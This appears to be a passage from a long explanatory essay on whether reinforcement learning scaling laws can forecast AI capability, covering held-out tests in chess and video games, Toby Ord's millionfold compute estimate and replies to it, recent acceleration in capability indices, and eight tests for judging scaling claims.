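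The chess result is compatible with the OpenAI figures, in which GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but very different scores. It comes from comparing models trained with the same recipe and the same amount of reinforcement learning, whereas OpenAI's models differed in their post-training. Loss can be a good guide to which starting model will benefit most from a given kind and amount of post-training without indicating how much post-training a model has received.

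To test the formula, the researchers left out all runs of one model size at a time and predicted them from the others. The typical error was 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points when they left out one of the three smaller sizes, but 4.8 points when they left out the largest. They use 4.8 points as their best estimate of the error for even larger models, although the largest model they tested was only 3.4 times the size of the second largest.

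The formula is a straight line in the logarithm of compute, so it would eventually pass a perfect score. Shen and colleagues warn that it is a local approximation and no evidence of unlimited improvement. They also derive how its slope depends on the part of the S-curve a run has reached. In the notation used above, the gain per tenfold increase at any point is about

2.3 · B · (share of the total gain already made) · (A − R)

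For a recipe that climbs from 20% to 60% with B equal to 1, this rate is 23 points per tenfold increase halfway up, 8 points when 90% of the gain is complete and under 1 point at 99%. Correct measurements of the same recipe at different points on the curve can therefore give slopes that differ by a factor of 25. The strongest chess models had low slopes on the easiest puzzles because they had almost nothing left to gain.

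Only the runs of the 20-million-parameter model were long enough to show a ceiling. Estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% across ten models of this size that differed only in how long they had been pretrained, and models with lower pretraining loss generally had higher ceilings. The ceiling thus depends on the starting model as well as the reinforcement learning recipe. The effect of reinforcement learning also depended on how success was measured. For the larger models, it raised the chance of solving a puzzle on the first attempt but barely changed the chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts.

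*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-curve and the straight line on the same training runs, and both had an average R² above 0.99, so a close fit can't show which shape is right. Extrapolations to twice the compute were highly reliable in mathematics and for the average over all tasks, but they varied more in programming and planning, where training was noisier.

### Forecasts a hundred times beyond the fit

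The longest extrapolation comes from *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, in which Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents at Google DeepMind to play StarPilot and Craftax, a game of exploration, combat and survival. They fitted scaling laws to runs of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP and tested them on runs of 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP.

They avoided the problem of uneven scores by giving the agents Elo ratings, the system that Jones had used for Hex. StarPilot and Craftax have no opponent, so the researchers had every agent play the same 1,024 levels and counted the higher score on each level as a win. From the win rates they calculated a rating for each agent, with random play set at zero. The best rating rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, by 241 points per tenfold increase in StarPilot and 224 in Craftax. These were the forecasts and results:

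| | StarPilot | Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted Elo at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1,152 | 2,043 |
| Actual Elo at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1,111 | 2,088 |
| Error in win rate | +5.8 points | −6.4 points |
| Predicted Elo at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1,393 | 2,267 |
| Actual Elo at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1,312 | 2,186 |
| Error in win rate | +11.3 points | +11.4 points |

An error of 11 percentage points means that an agent with the predicted rating would beat the real one about 61% of the time, instead of the 50% expected from a perfect forecast. Zheng and colleagues regard the laws as strongly predictive, and by the standards of reinforcement learning they are. But the error looks larger in terms of compute. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, both agents fell about 80 Elo points short, a third of what a tenfold increase in compute should add, so they reached only the rating predicted for less than half of their compute.

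The Craftax errors also changed sign, which suggests that progress slowed. Agents trained at the model size given by the law had a rating of 2,063 at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 2,186 at 10¹⁹, a gain of 123 points where the line predicted 224. Part of the gap may come from the choice of model size, because the researchers tried only one size in each game at 10¹⁹ FLOP. In StarPilot, the rating rose by 210 points over the same range, compared with a predicted 241.

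The same kind of line worked much worse for mean return. In StarPilot it fitted the small runs well but extrapolated poorly, and in Craftax it didn't even fit the small runs. The same agents' Elo ratings were predictable, but a rating only measures an agent's strength relative to the other agents in the comparison, not how many enemies it will defeat or how far it will get. The largest Craftax agents achieved 54.0% on the game's benchmark, where the best published result had been 20.6%, but the Elo line had forecast only a rating, not that percentage.

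The laws were also useful for choosing settings. The recommended model size was 31% too large in StarPilot and 3% too large in Craftax at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and neither error reduced performance much. The best model size grew with compute, with exponents of 0.44 and 0.43, close to the 0.5 found for language. This gives some support to the idea in Hilton and colleagues' study that careful measurement would give about 0.5 in every domain. Pretraining may be a better guide to how to split a compute budget than to how much that budget will achieve.

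### The reversal in Craftax

In Craftax, the best model size did not always grow with compute at small scale, although people usually assume it does. The larger of two models did better at 10¹⁴ FLOP, worse at 3 × 10¹⁴ and better again at 10¹⁵.

Zheng and colleagues trace this to the design of the game. An agent earns rewards for defeating enemies and for entering the dungeon on the next level down. The way down from the first level is open from the start, although it lies inside a mountain and is hard to reach, while on every other level the agent has to defeat eight enemies to open it. The agents first learned to fight. Around 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, they began learning to enter the dungeon, which earned more reward, and stopped fighting on the way there. They were replacing one skill with another, so they didn't need a larger network to hold both, and the smaller model had the advantage because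 it got more practice for the same compute.

The researchers' records of which goals the agents reached fit this account, though they call it a conjecture. They connect it to ray interference, in which learning from one source of reward suppresses learning from another. The neglected problems in Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that something similar happens in language models. The reversal was not visible in the overall Elo line for Craftax and happened mostly below the range of the fit. A laboratory that had compared the two models only at 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP would have chosen the wrong one for every larger run.

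The reversal is the main reason Zheng and colleagues doubt that one universal scaling law covers all reinforcement learning. How an agent's skills compete depends on the rewards and rules of its environment, and perhaps on the algorithm, though they tested only one. Pretraining has no obvious counterpart, because a model that stops predicting one kind of text correctly incurs a higher loss whenever that text appears.

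### Comparing the forecasts

The four studies with held-out tests can be set beside the Delphi forecast from pretraining:

| Study | Measure and shape | Furthest test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues | Pass rate, S-curve | 2 to 3 times the compute | Close, but mostly on the plateau |
| Tan and colleagues | Failure rate, power law | 2.25 times the model size | Slope close, level not predicted |
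| Shen and colleagues | Puzzle score, straight line | 3.4 times the model size | Typical error of 4.8 points |
| Zheng and colleagues | Elo, straight line | 100 times the compute | Off by a factor of about 2 in compute |
| Delphi (pretraining) | Loss, power law with a floor | 300 times the compute | Off by roughly 10% in compute |

Together, the four studies give good support to the weak claim that more reinforcement learning compute brings higher scores, as long as the recipe is stable and the test resembles the training tasks. They give some support to the strong claim that small runs can predict larger ones. But the constants in every successful forecast came from reinforcement learning runs in the same setup, and no two studies used both the same measure and the same curve shape. Someone with only the pretraining law could not have predicted a ceiling of 61% for one recipe and 52% for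 another, or that Elo would scale smoothly where mean return did not.

The tests on language models also cover smaller increases in compute than developers make. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, and a similar increase between two versions of xAI's Grok. None of these studies tests a language model forecast over an increase that large. Khatri and colleagues' longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek had used the same number, on slower chips, for the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero. The test in games covered a hundredfold increase in compute but ended at 10¹⁹ FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the compute in the largest Delphi run.

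The longest test by Khatri and colleagues predicted the end of a run from its beginning, while the Delphi team predicted a separate, larger run with a larger model. The Delphi prediction is closer to the kind a laboratory needs when it plans its next system.

The tasks are also narrow. They are mathematics problems, some programming and planning, chess puzzles and video games, and nearly all have a fixed set of problems or levels and a quick automatic check. Khatri and colleagues list multi-turn tasks, work by agents and long-form reasoning among subjects for future study. None of these experiments fits a curve to results from a model that spends hours using a browser or working through a large codebase, where each attempt takes a lot of compute and success is harder to check. They also don't show what happens to the ceiling when developers keep adding new tasks as compute grows, the approach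 Amodei described for Anthropic.

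## Estimating reinforcement learning's returns from published charts

The companies that train the largest models have published very little about how their reinforcement learning scales. OpenAI has released a few training curves, with the compute figures removed. Toby Ord used them to estimate how much models improve as reinforcement learning compute increases, and got the millionfold figure that Patel cited. His estimate bears on step 4 of the forecasters' argument, which requires each increase in compute to improve models enough to reach the forecast capability.

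### From two slopes to a factor of a million

Ord (2025), in *How well does RL scale*, starts with two charts from OpenAI's announcement of o1, its first reasoning model. Both plot accuracy on the AIME mathematics contest against compute, on a logarithmic axis that covers roughly a hundredfold range. One chart varies the compute spent on reinforcement learning. The other varies inference compute, which the finished model spends on each answer, mostly by writing more tokens. His reasoning runs as follows:

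1. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to about 80%.
2. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to about 66%, roughly half the slope. Going from 20% to 80% would therefore take four tenfold increases instead of two, or 10,000 times the compute.
3. Ten times the reinforcement learning compute is thus worth √10, or about three times, the inference compute.
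4. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. From Jones's work on board games and an estimate by Epoch AI, Ord concludes that matching such a step takes about 1,000 times more inference.
5. A thousandfold increase is three tenfold increases. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many, so a GPT-sized step takes 10⁶, or a million, times the compute.

Ord checked the slope against a chart from the launch of o3, in which four tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute raised accuracy on another version of AIME from about 26% to 88%. He also found that o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, which had about ten times as much reinforcement learning compute. Similarly, o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on two other benchmarks. However, Ord inferred from the pattern itself that GPT-5 had ten times o3's reinforcement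 learning compute, so that comparison can't confirm the pattern.

The figure of 10,000 holds up fairly well as a reading of the charts. A straight line through the o1 percentages gives about 4,300, and an S-curve between 0% and 100% gives about 11,000. The o3 chart gives between 4,500 and 7,400. The conversion into GPT-sized steps is more fragile, because it multiplies two exponents:

reinforcement learning factor = (pretraining factor)^(1.5 × 2)

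The 1.5 is the exchange rate between pretraining and inference, and the 2 is the exchange rate between inference and reinforcement learning. Modest changes to either have a large effect on the result:

| Assumption | Combined exponent | Compute for a GPT-sized step |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's figures | 3 | 1,000,000 times |
| Straight line through the o1 percentages | 2.7 | 285,000 times |
| Extra inference worth as much as extra pretraining | 2 | 10,000 times |
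| Reinforcement learning slope twice as steep | 1.5 | 1,000 times |

### Straight lines on a logarithmic axis

If a score rises by k points with every tenfold increase in compute, then gaining g points requires 10^(g/k) times as much compute. In the o1 training chart, the score rises by about 16.5 points per tenfold increase, so each 10-point gain requires about four times as much compute as the model has used so far. A 30-point gain requires about 66 times as much.

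Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), also by Ord, contrasts this with the chart of Moore's law, where the vertical axis is logarithmic and a straight line means exponential progress. When the horizontal axis is logarithmic, a straight line means that steady progress requires exponentially growing resources.

Brute force produces the same pattern. *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 study that the essay cites, ran language models up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best answer. Its curves were also nearly straight between about 20% and 80%. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt varies between problems, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 in 10,000 to certainty:

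| Attempts per problem | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11% |
| 10 | 32% |
| 100 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 80% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

This model doesn't learn between attempts, yet its score rises by about 24 points per tenfold increase in the middle of the range, compared with about 30 on the o1 inference chart. A straight line therefore can't show that a method beats brute force without a comparison of the two on the same problems with the same compute. Ord guesses that o1 beats brute force, but finds little evidence for it in the published data.

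The launch of o3 shows how easily such charts mislead. On ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that most people find easy, o3 scored up to 88%, compared with 32% for o1. But o3's best result used more than 1,000 times as much compute as the cheapest o1 setting and cost about $3,000 per task, while an untrained person can do a task for $3. OpenAI had also fine-tuned o3 for the benchmark, and the chart doesn't compare the two models at equal cost.

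### Cheap at first, expensive later

A poor return can still be a good bargain while reinforcement learning makes up a tiny part of the training bill. The table takes pretraining compute as 1 and multiplies reinforcement learning compute by ten in each row:

| Reinforcement learning compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
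| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

A chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had reached the third row, though that chart has no numbers either. Ord estimated in October 2025 that developers had already increased reinforcement learning compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost nearly a millionfold. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 graphics processors, so an increase of that size would require 200 billion processors running for the same time. Ord thought that one more tenfold increase might bring another jump beyond GPT-5, and that scaling would then stop being cheap.

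Companies reach that point at different times. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Dylan Patel (2026) estimated that Google's post-training compute for Gemini 2.5 Pro was probably under 5% of the model's pretraining compute. At 5%, post-training compute could grow twentyfold before the two were equal.

### Objections and replies

Epoch AI thinks the data are too limited for strong conclusions. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that the charts lack axis numbers and have few data points, and advises taking the 10,000-fold figure "with a grain of salt". It adds that a better algorithm can change the slope, citing experiments in which performance rose more than twice as steeply with a newer recipe as with an older one, though with far less compute than o1. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on reinforcement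 learning while it cost so little. If later recipes doubled the slope, a GPT-sized step would take a thousand times the compute instead of a million.

Changes between releases could bias the estimate in the other direction. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so better pretraining would not explain the gains. But OpenAI probably improved its tasks and algorithms too. If so, crediting the whole gain to compute overstates compute's effect, and the true factor would be even larger than Ord's.

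All the training curves come from OpenAI. Ord argues that other leading companies' models are about as good as OpenAI's, so none of them can be getting much better returns. This is weak evidence, since two companies can reach similar scores with very different amounts of compute.

A reader of Ord's essay raised a more basic problem with converting training into tokens. Reinforcement learning can raise the highest score a model reaches however long it thinks, and a model with less training cannot get past its own limit by using more tokens. The reader doubted that Grok 4 without most of its reinforcement learning could catch up by using 100 times the inference compute. Ord replied that training makes longer reasoning useful, by a factor of about 30 in one comparison, and that most of the benefit comes from this. He is concerned that users then pay for the longer reasoning with every answer.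 The exchange rate of ten to three therefore applies only to problems the older model could solve with more time.

Epoch AI agrees about the extra tokens but expects the burden to be temporary. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The cost of reaching that score fell by a factor of three in those eight months. Across tasks, Epoch very roughly estimates that the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

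Ord had attributed the poor returns to the small amount of information in a pass-or-fail reward. Another commenter, Jacob, pointed out that this would not by itself flatten the curve. Ord agreed, and found a partial explanation in DeepSeek's R1, whose attempts grew steadily from about 500 to 9,000 tokens during training. If length grows in proportion to the number of updates, total compute grows with the square of that number. A hundredfold increase in compute then allows only ten times as many updates, which halves the slope on a logarithmic axis.

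Jacob guessed that the true exponent was between 1.5 and 2, rather than Ord's 3. With those exponents, a GPT-sized step would take 1,000 to 10,000 times the compute. He also expected the gap to narrow as companies spent more on training tasks, because compute had initially been much cheaper to increase than good data.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute, argued that the exact slope may not matter much. If reinforcement learning scales more slowly than pretraining and companies use similar amounts of compute for both, it adds nothing to the overall speed of scaling, however slow it is. Its slope matters once pretraining runs out of text, which Nesov expects at around 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP. He also expects reinforcement learning to get a large share of compute even if its returns are poor, because it teaches some skills that pretraining can't. Its ideal share might be 5% for skills that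 either method can teach, but a company might still give it 70% of its compute because of the skills that only reinforcement learning can teach.

How much reinforcement learning adds to overall progress depends on how its gains combine with those from pretraining. Suppose a tenfold increase in pretraining adds 3 points and a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds 1, as Ord's exponent implies. If the gains add up, the best split gives reinforcement learning a quarter of the compute at every budget, and a tenfold larger budget brings 4 points instead of the 3 from pretraining alone. If both methods teach the same things, reinforcement learning adds little, as Nesov says. In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, the two stages interact. When they extrapolate their fitted law, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rises with the total budget.

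Ord accepted that companies would spend on both methods, but he worried that if pretraining slowed, they would have no other way to turn a one-off training cost into much more capability. Nesov replied that the growth of compute itself was slowing, because the industry could not finance the current pace for more than another two or three years.

Ord's estimate also transfers results from one setting to another, so it has to meet the same standard as optimistic estimates. Ord extends slopes from one company's mathematics scores to capability in general, takes an exchange rate partly from board games, and then projects another six tenfold increases in compute. He calls the result an educated guess. The charts behind his million-fold figure have much the same gaps as Amodei's log-linear curves, for which Amodei gave no compute range and no fixed recipe. Anyone who dismisses the curves for those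 reasons can't treat Ord's figure as established.

### Progress after the estimate

Capability growth did not slow in the year after Ord's essay. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose at about 9 points a year between o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5 Pro in October 2025. In Epoch AI's data, it then rose 12 points in the eight months to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 18 a year. The difference between the two rates is less certain than it looks, because each score is uncertain by around 3 points either way and no model released by mid-August beat Fable 5.

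METR's time horizons were also doubling about every 3.6 months, Kinniment and colleagues estimated in November 2026. That is tenfold growth per year, compared with 3.3-fold at the older doubling time of 7 months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, had already calculated tenfold growth and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable fraction of compute spending. The November estimate shows no slowdown yet, but the forecast allows for one as late as 2027.

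Ord told a commenter that he expected progress to slow, but his main claim was only that adding compute would help less than it used to. He left open whether AI systems that help with research would make up for that.

### Explanations for the speed-up

The timing of the acceleration only partly fits reinforcement learning as the cause. Epoch AI's first analysis found that growth in its index became 90% faster in April 2024 and that growth in METR's time horizon became 40% faster that October. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September, too late to explain a change in April. Epoch AI's later analysis fits separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, so its September break results from how Epoch AI grouped the models.

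*I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong forum post, similarly fits separate lines to models that write out their reasoning and models that don't. It treats the result as good evidence that written reasoning caused the change. But when the date of the break is estimated from the data, it falls in February or March 2024, and several models without written reasoning are on the faster trend. With so few record-setting models, the estimated date can easily be wrong by months.

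Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, credits the speed-up mainly to the long reasoning that models learn through RLVR. He adds that early reasoning models such as o1 gained nothing from thinking for longer than they had in training, while some newer ones keep improving far beyond that point. If he is right, Ord's estimate from o1 of how many tokens are equivalent to a given amount of training may not apply to newer models.

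Researchers disagree more about the acceleration since late 2025. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also found that AI systems doing AI research probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

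The writer nostalgebraist suspects instead that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. OpenAI's speed-up accounts for the 2024 break in the industry's trend. If reinforcement learning had doubled the pace of progress and AI systems doing research had then doubled it again, progress should now be four times as fast as before, but each company sped up only once.

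Epoch AI's scores support part of this account. Anthropic's best score rose by about 12 points a year from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then until Fable 5. But late reinforcement learning at Anthropic would not explain a second acceleration at OpenAI, whose best score rose by about 13 points a year between September 2024 and October 2025 and by about 21 points a year over the next six months. The second figure falls to 15 if the period is extended to July 2026, when OpenAI's next model failed to set a record, so the apparent acceleration may be noise. If it was real, it could also have come from better base models, since Kourabi and Patel reported in January 2026 that OpenAI had fixed its pretraining problems.

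In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks that reinforcement learning made progress easier and that AI labour also added to research effort. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale*, Redwood Research doubts that a new method should count as an addition to the trend, because past progress would have slowed without a stream of such advances.

### Rates of progress and returns to compute

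Even if reinforcement learning caused all of the acceleration, its return on compute would remain unknown, as it does for the step from o1 to o3. The yearly gain is

points per year = (points per tenfold increase) × (tenfold increases per year) + everything else

and the trend reveals only the total. On Epoch AI's index, the pace rose from 6 to 14 points a year. If all 8 extra points came from reinforcement learning compute, each tenfold increase brought 8 points if developers multiplied that compute by ten each year, but fewer than 3 if they multiplied it by a thousand. Better tasks, better algorithms or longer answers would lower both figures.

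Fast progress is compatible with returns as poor as Ord estimates. In Epoch AI's earlier data, GPT-4 scores 21 points above InstructGPT, a model of GPT-3's size, and GPT-5 Pro scores 22 points above GPT-4o. If Kourabi and Patel are right that GPT-4o and GPT-5 Pro share a base model, and Ord is right that reinforcement learning compute had grown about a millionfold by then, that growth accompanied a gain about as large as the one from InstructGPT to GPT-4. The agreement with Ord's estimate is only rough, because InstructGPT's score could be anywhere from 80 to 112 and GPT-5 Pro's gain includes every other improvement in post-training.

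The record counts against forecasts that inferred an early slowdown in AI progress from the slope alone. Those forecasts assumed that progress would follow the returns to reinforcement learning compute under 2024 recipes. But developers could also improve the recipes and the base models, and those that had spent little on reinforcement learning could still increase it cheaply. The same record doesn't show that the next tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute will bring as large a gain, because most of the growth so far happened while reinforcement learning was a small part of training costs.

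## Tests that separate supported scaling claims from unsupported ones

Eight tests help to find the gaps in a scaling claim, whether it is optimistic or pessimistic:

1. The claim names its measure, its recipe and its range of compute. "Reinforcement learning scales" fails, because no result could contradict it.
2. Its data come from the method it describes. A claim about reinforcement learning that cites only pretraining losses fails.
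3. The curve predicted larger runs that played no part in the fit. A curve fitted to every available run fails, however closely it matches them.
4. The prediction goes only a modest distance beyond the fitted range. A forecast six tenfold increases ahead fails if the data cover two.
5. Someone compared rival curves by how well they predict. The claim fails if its author tried one shape, or chose among shapes by closeness of fit alone.
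6. The forecast has an error range, and outsiders can reproduce the fit. A single number from unpublished data fails.
7. The researchers disclose failed and excluded runs. The claim fails if readers see only the runs that followed the curve.
8. A claim that carries a result from one setup to another shows that the two share a cause. A list of resemblances fails.

### Measure, recipe and source of data

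A claim that performance is predictable can be true on one measure and false on another, even for the same runs. In the games that Zheng and colleagues studied, Elo ratings followed a line and mean return did not. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 papers on scaling, advises against mixing results from different tasks or datasets in one fit. Even for the same set of models, the predicted performance and the best ratio of data to model size both change with the test. The recipe also matters, since changing only the numerical precision moved the ceiling by 9 points in one comparison by Khatri and colleagues.

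A scaling claim about a method needs data from that method because setups differ so much. In the earlier example, even after five setups had been measured, the compute requirement of a sixth was uncertain by a factor of about 2,000.

### Predicting runs outside the fit

A curve with enough adjustable constants can match any set of points, so matching the points used to fit it is weak evidence that the curve is right. Zhao writes that the useful scaling law is the one that predicts held-out runs at the scale where people will make decisions, not the one with the most elegant formula.

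The choice of which runs to hold out determines what a test measures. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that removing runs at random mostly tests interpolation, because every missing run still has neighbours on all sides. Removing the largest runs tests extrapolation. In one such test, *Skaling* held out the 112 most expensive runs of a dataset and refitted several formulas to the cheaper ones. Its own formula predicted the missing losses with an average error of 0.6%, compared with about 2.3% for the Chinchilla formula. The Chinchilla formula was least accurate on runs close to the best balance of model size and data, where its error reached 3.5%. These are the runs a developer is most likely to want.

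Held-out runs become a weaker test of a curve once researchers use them to choose it. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) selects among formulas by their error on held-out points. This is much better than selecting by closeness of fit, but the chosen formula's error on those points will tend to be smaller than its error on new ones. A forecast published before the large run starts, like the one for Delphi, avoids this problem.

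A held-out test should also be hard to pass. It supports a scaling law only to the extent that the law predicts the result better than a simple guess such as "no further change". On the longest run by Khatri and colleagues, that guess would have been almost as accurate as the scaling law.

### How far a fit can reach

Li and colleagues report no consensus among researchers on how many orders of magnitude a scaling law can cross and stay accurate. In most of the papers they surveyed, all the trained models had under a billion parameters.

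Noise alone limits how far a fitted line can be extrapolated. Suppose a laboratory has five runs spread evenly over a hundredfold range of compute, as in the fits by Zheng and colleagues, and the scores scatter around a straight line with a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error of the fitted line is then 1.5 points at the largest run. It grows to 2.7 points at ten times that run's compute, 3.9 points at a hundred times and 8.9 points at a million times.

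Those figures assume that a straight line is the right shape. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) attaches a similar condition to its own error band, which widens with the logarithm of the extrapolation distance, and adds that estimating the loss floor makes the forecast even less certain. *Small-Scale Experiments* fitted separate laws to independent samples of 128 small runs each, using models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The laws agreed near the data, and small-scale laws extrapolated successfully over one order of magnitude. Much further out, each forecast was mostly an estimate of the floor, and those estimates varied wildly. Comparing two recipes at that distance therefore mostly means comparing unreliable estimates of their floors.

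Still, there is no fixed limit on how far a fit can be extrapolated. The Delphi forecast was accurate about two and a half orders of magnitude beyond a fit that covered only two, but it used a carefully controlled recipe and a measure known to behave smoothly. A long extrapolation without those advantages deserves much less trust.

### Breaks in the curve

A longer extrapolation also gives the curve more room to change slope. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for curves that do this. With one break it reads

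y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c·f)

Here y is the performance measure and x is compute, data or another input. The constant a is the limit that y approaches, b sets the height of the curve and c₀ is the slope before the break. The break lies at x = d, changes the slope by c, and is sharper when f is smaller. Each further break multiplies the second term by another factor of the same form and adds three constants. Subtracting a and plotting on logarithmic axes gives a series of nearly straight segments joined by bends.

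Caballero and colleagues compared this formula with four simpler ones on larger runs left out of the fits. It was the most accurate on 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the language tasks. It also extrapolated some published reinforcement learning curves well, including AlphaZero's results in Connect Four. But they note that with enough breaks the formula can fit any smooth curve, so a close fit is not evidence for it. To choose the number of breaks, they suggest setting aside the largest few of the runs available for fitting and seeing which number predicts them best. The still larger runs are kept for the final check.

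Their most important result for forecasters is that more runs well before a sharp break in the curve would not have revealed it. They trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers and averaged over 1,000 training runs at each dataset size. Performance began to improve much faster at around 415 training examples, but to predict the rest of the curve, they needed data from runs with at least 720 examples. Even with noiseless simulated data, they still needed points up to 415 examples.

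Reinforcement learning could have such breaks too, for example when suitable problems run out. Earlier data can't rule them out, so a claim can pass all eight tests and still be wrong. Its author can at least say what would make them withdraw the forecast. Khatri and colleagues advise developers to watch the share of attempts that hit the length limit, because a high share is a reliable warning of instability.

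### Three curves through the same data

Extrapolation can fail even without a change of slope, because smooth curves of different shapes can agree almost perfectly over the range of the data. Suppose a recipe's true curve is an S-curve with a starting score of 0, a ceiling of 80% and B equal to 0.5, and a laboratory has runs between 0.3 and 3.3 times the midpoint compute, an elevenfold range. The table compares this curve with two others that match it at both ends of that range. One is a straight line in the logarithm of compute, and the other is an S-curve with a ceiling of 100%, a B of 0.41 and a midpoint at 2.8 times as much compute.

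| Compute, relative to the true midpoint | True S-curve, ceiling 80% | Straight line | S-curve, ceiling 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 28.3% | 28.3% | 28.3% |
| 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 39.4% |
| 3.3 | 51.6% | 51.6% | 51.6% |
| 10 | 60.8% | 62.4% | 62.8% |
| 30 | 67.6% | 73.0% | 72.7% |
| 100 | 72.7% | 84.7% | 81.4% |
| 1,000 | 77.5% | 107.1% | 91.9% |

Inside the laboratory's range, the straight line stays within about 0.13 percentage points of the true curve. A test with 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems can have a sampling error of up to 0.4 points, so the laboratory could not tell the two apart. At 100 times the midpoint, the line and the curve differ by 12 points, and at 1,000 times, the line predicts an impossible score. That rules out the line but still leaves two S-curves to choose between, which differ by 14 points at 1,000 times the midpoint.

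A run at 30 times the midpoint would help. It costs less than a third as much as a run at 100 times, and at that point the true curve, which has a ceiling of 80%, is already about 5 points below both the line and the curve with the higher ceiling. A score of 73% would rule out the 80% ceiling but would not show whether the line or the higher ceiling was right.

Khatri and colleagues used a longer run to decide between a power law and an S-curve that implied different ceilings for a real recipe. Forecasters who study trends over time can't produce more data on demand, but they can test their curves on past data. In its analysis of whether AI progress had sped up, Epoch AI compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early part of the record and measured the error on later AI models, mainly those from the next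 six months. Then it added one more observation to the fit and repeated the test. It also left out observations in turn to see whether the ranking of the curves changed.

On three of the four metrics, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. The pair of lines also benefited from hindsight, since nobody would have fitted a separate line to reasoning models before those models existed. Testing curves on past data can rule out those that predict badly, but it is a weaker test than a forecast made in advance.

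### Error ranges and reproducible fits

Most existing methods for estimating scaling laws produce a single best estimate, according to *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025). Without an error range, readers can't tell whether a prediction that is off by five points is evidence against the scaling law.

A forecast's error range can also be wrong. For one model that classifies images, the language-vision study forecast an accuracy of 77.7%, with a 95% interval from 77.1% to 78.3%. The measured accuracy was 78.4%, just outside the interval. One such miss means little, since about one 95% interval in twenty should miss. If a quarter of a study's intervals missed, its stated ranges would be too narrow even if every central forecast was close. Practical Scaling Laws uses conformal prediction, which sets the width of the range from the errors a formula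 makes on data it was not fitted to.

Few researchers publish enough for others to check their scaling-law fits. In the survey by Li and colleagues, 40 of the 51 papers described how the models were trained, but only 28 described how the curve was fitted and only 19 included analysis code. More than half reported no meaningful check that the scaling law was correct. Most of these papers are about language models and only a few are about reinforcement learning, so much of the pretraining literature would also fail the tests.

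The missing details can change the answer. Fitting software searches for the best constants from a starting guess. When Li and colleagues fitted the reconstructed Chinchilla data starting from the published Chinchilla constants, the software returned almost the same constants. A search from 4,500 different starting points found other constants that fit the data better. Someone who started from the published values could have mistaken the first result for independent confirmation. When Li and colleagues tried the formula from the 2020 OpenAI study, their fits kept implying that the best amount of training data was a single data point. They suspect this was partly because the study left out so many details of its procedure.

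Li and colleagues offer a checklist of what to report, but warn that no known set of practices guarantees a good fit. They judged their own fits only by comparing them with published results, and that comparison would not satisfy the held-out test.

### Failed and excluded runs

The choice of runs used to fit a scaling law can also determine the result. Li and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula once to runs with at most 18 training tokens per parameter and once to runs with at least 22. For budgets above 10²² FLOP, the first fit recommended fewer than 18 tokens per parameter and the second recommended more than 22. Neither set included runs at the usual recommendation of 20, and a reader who saw only one fit could not tell that its recommendation came from the choice of runs.

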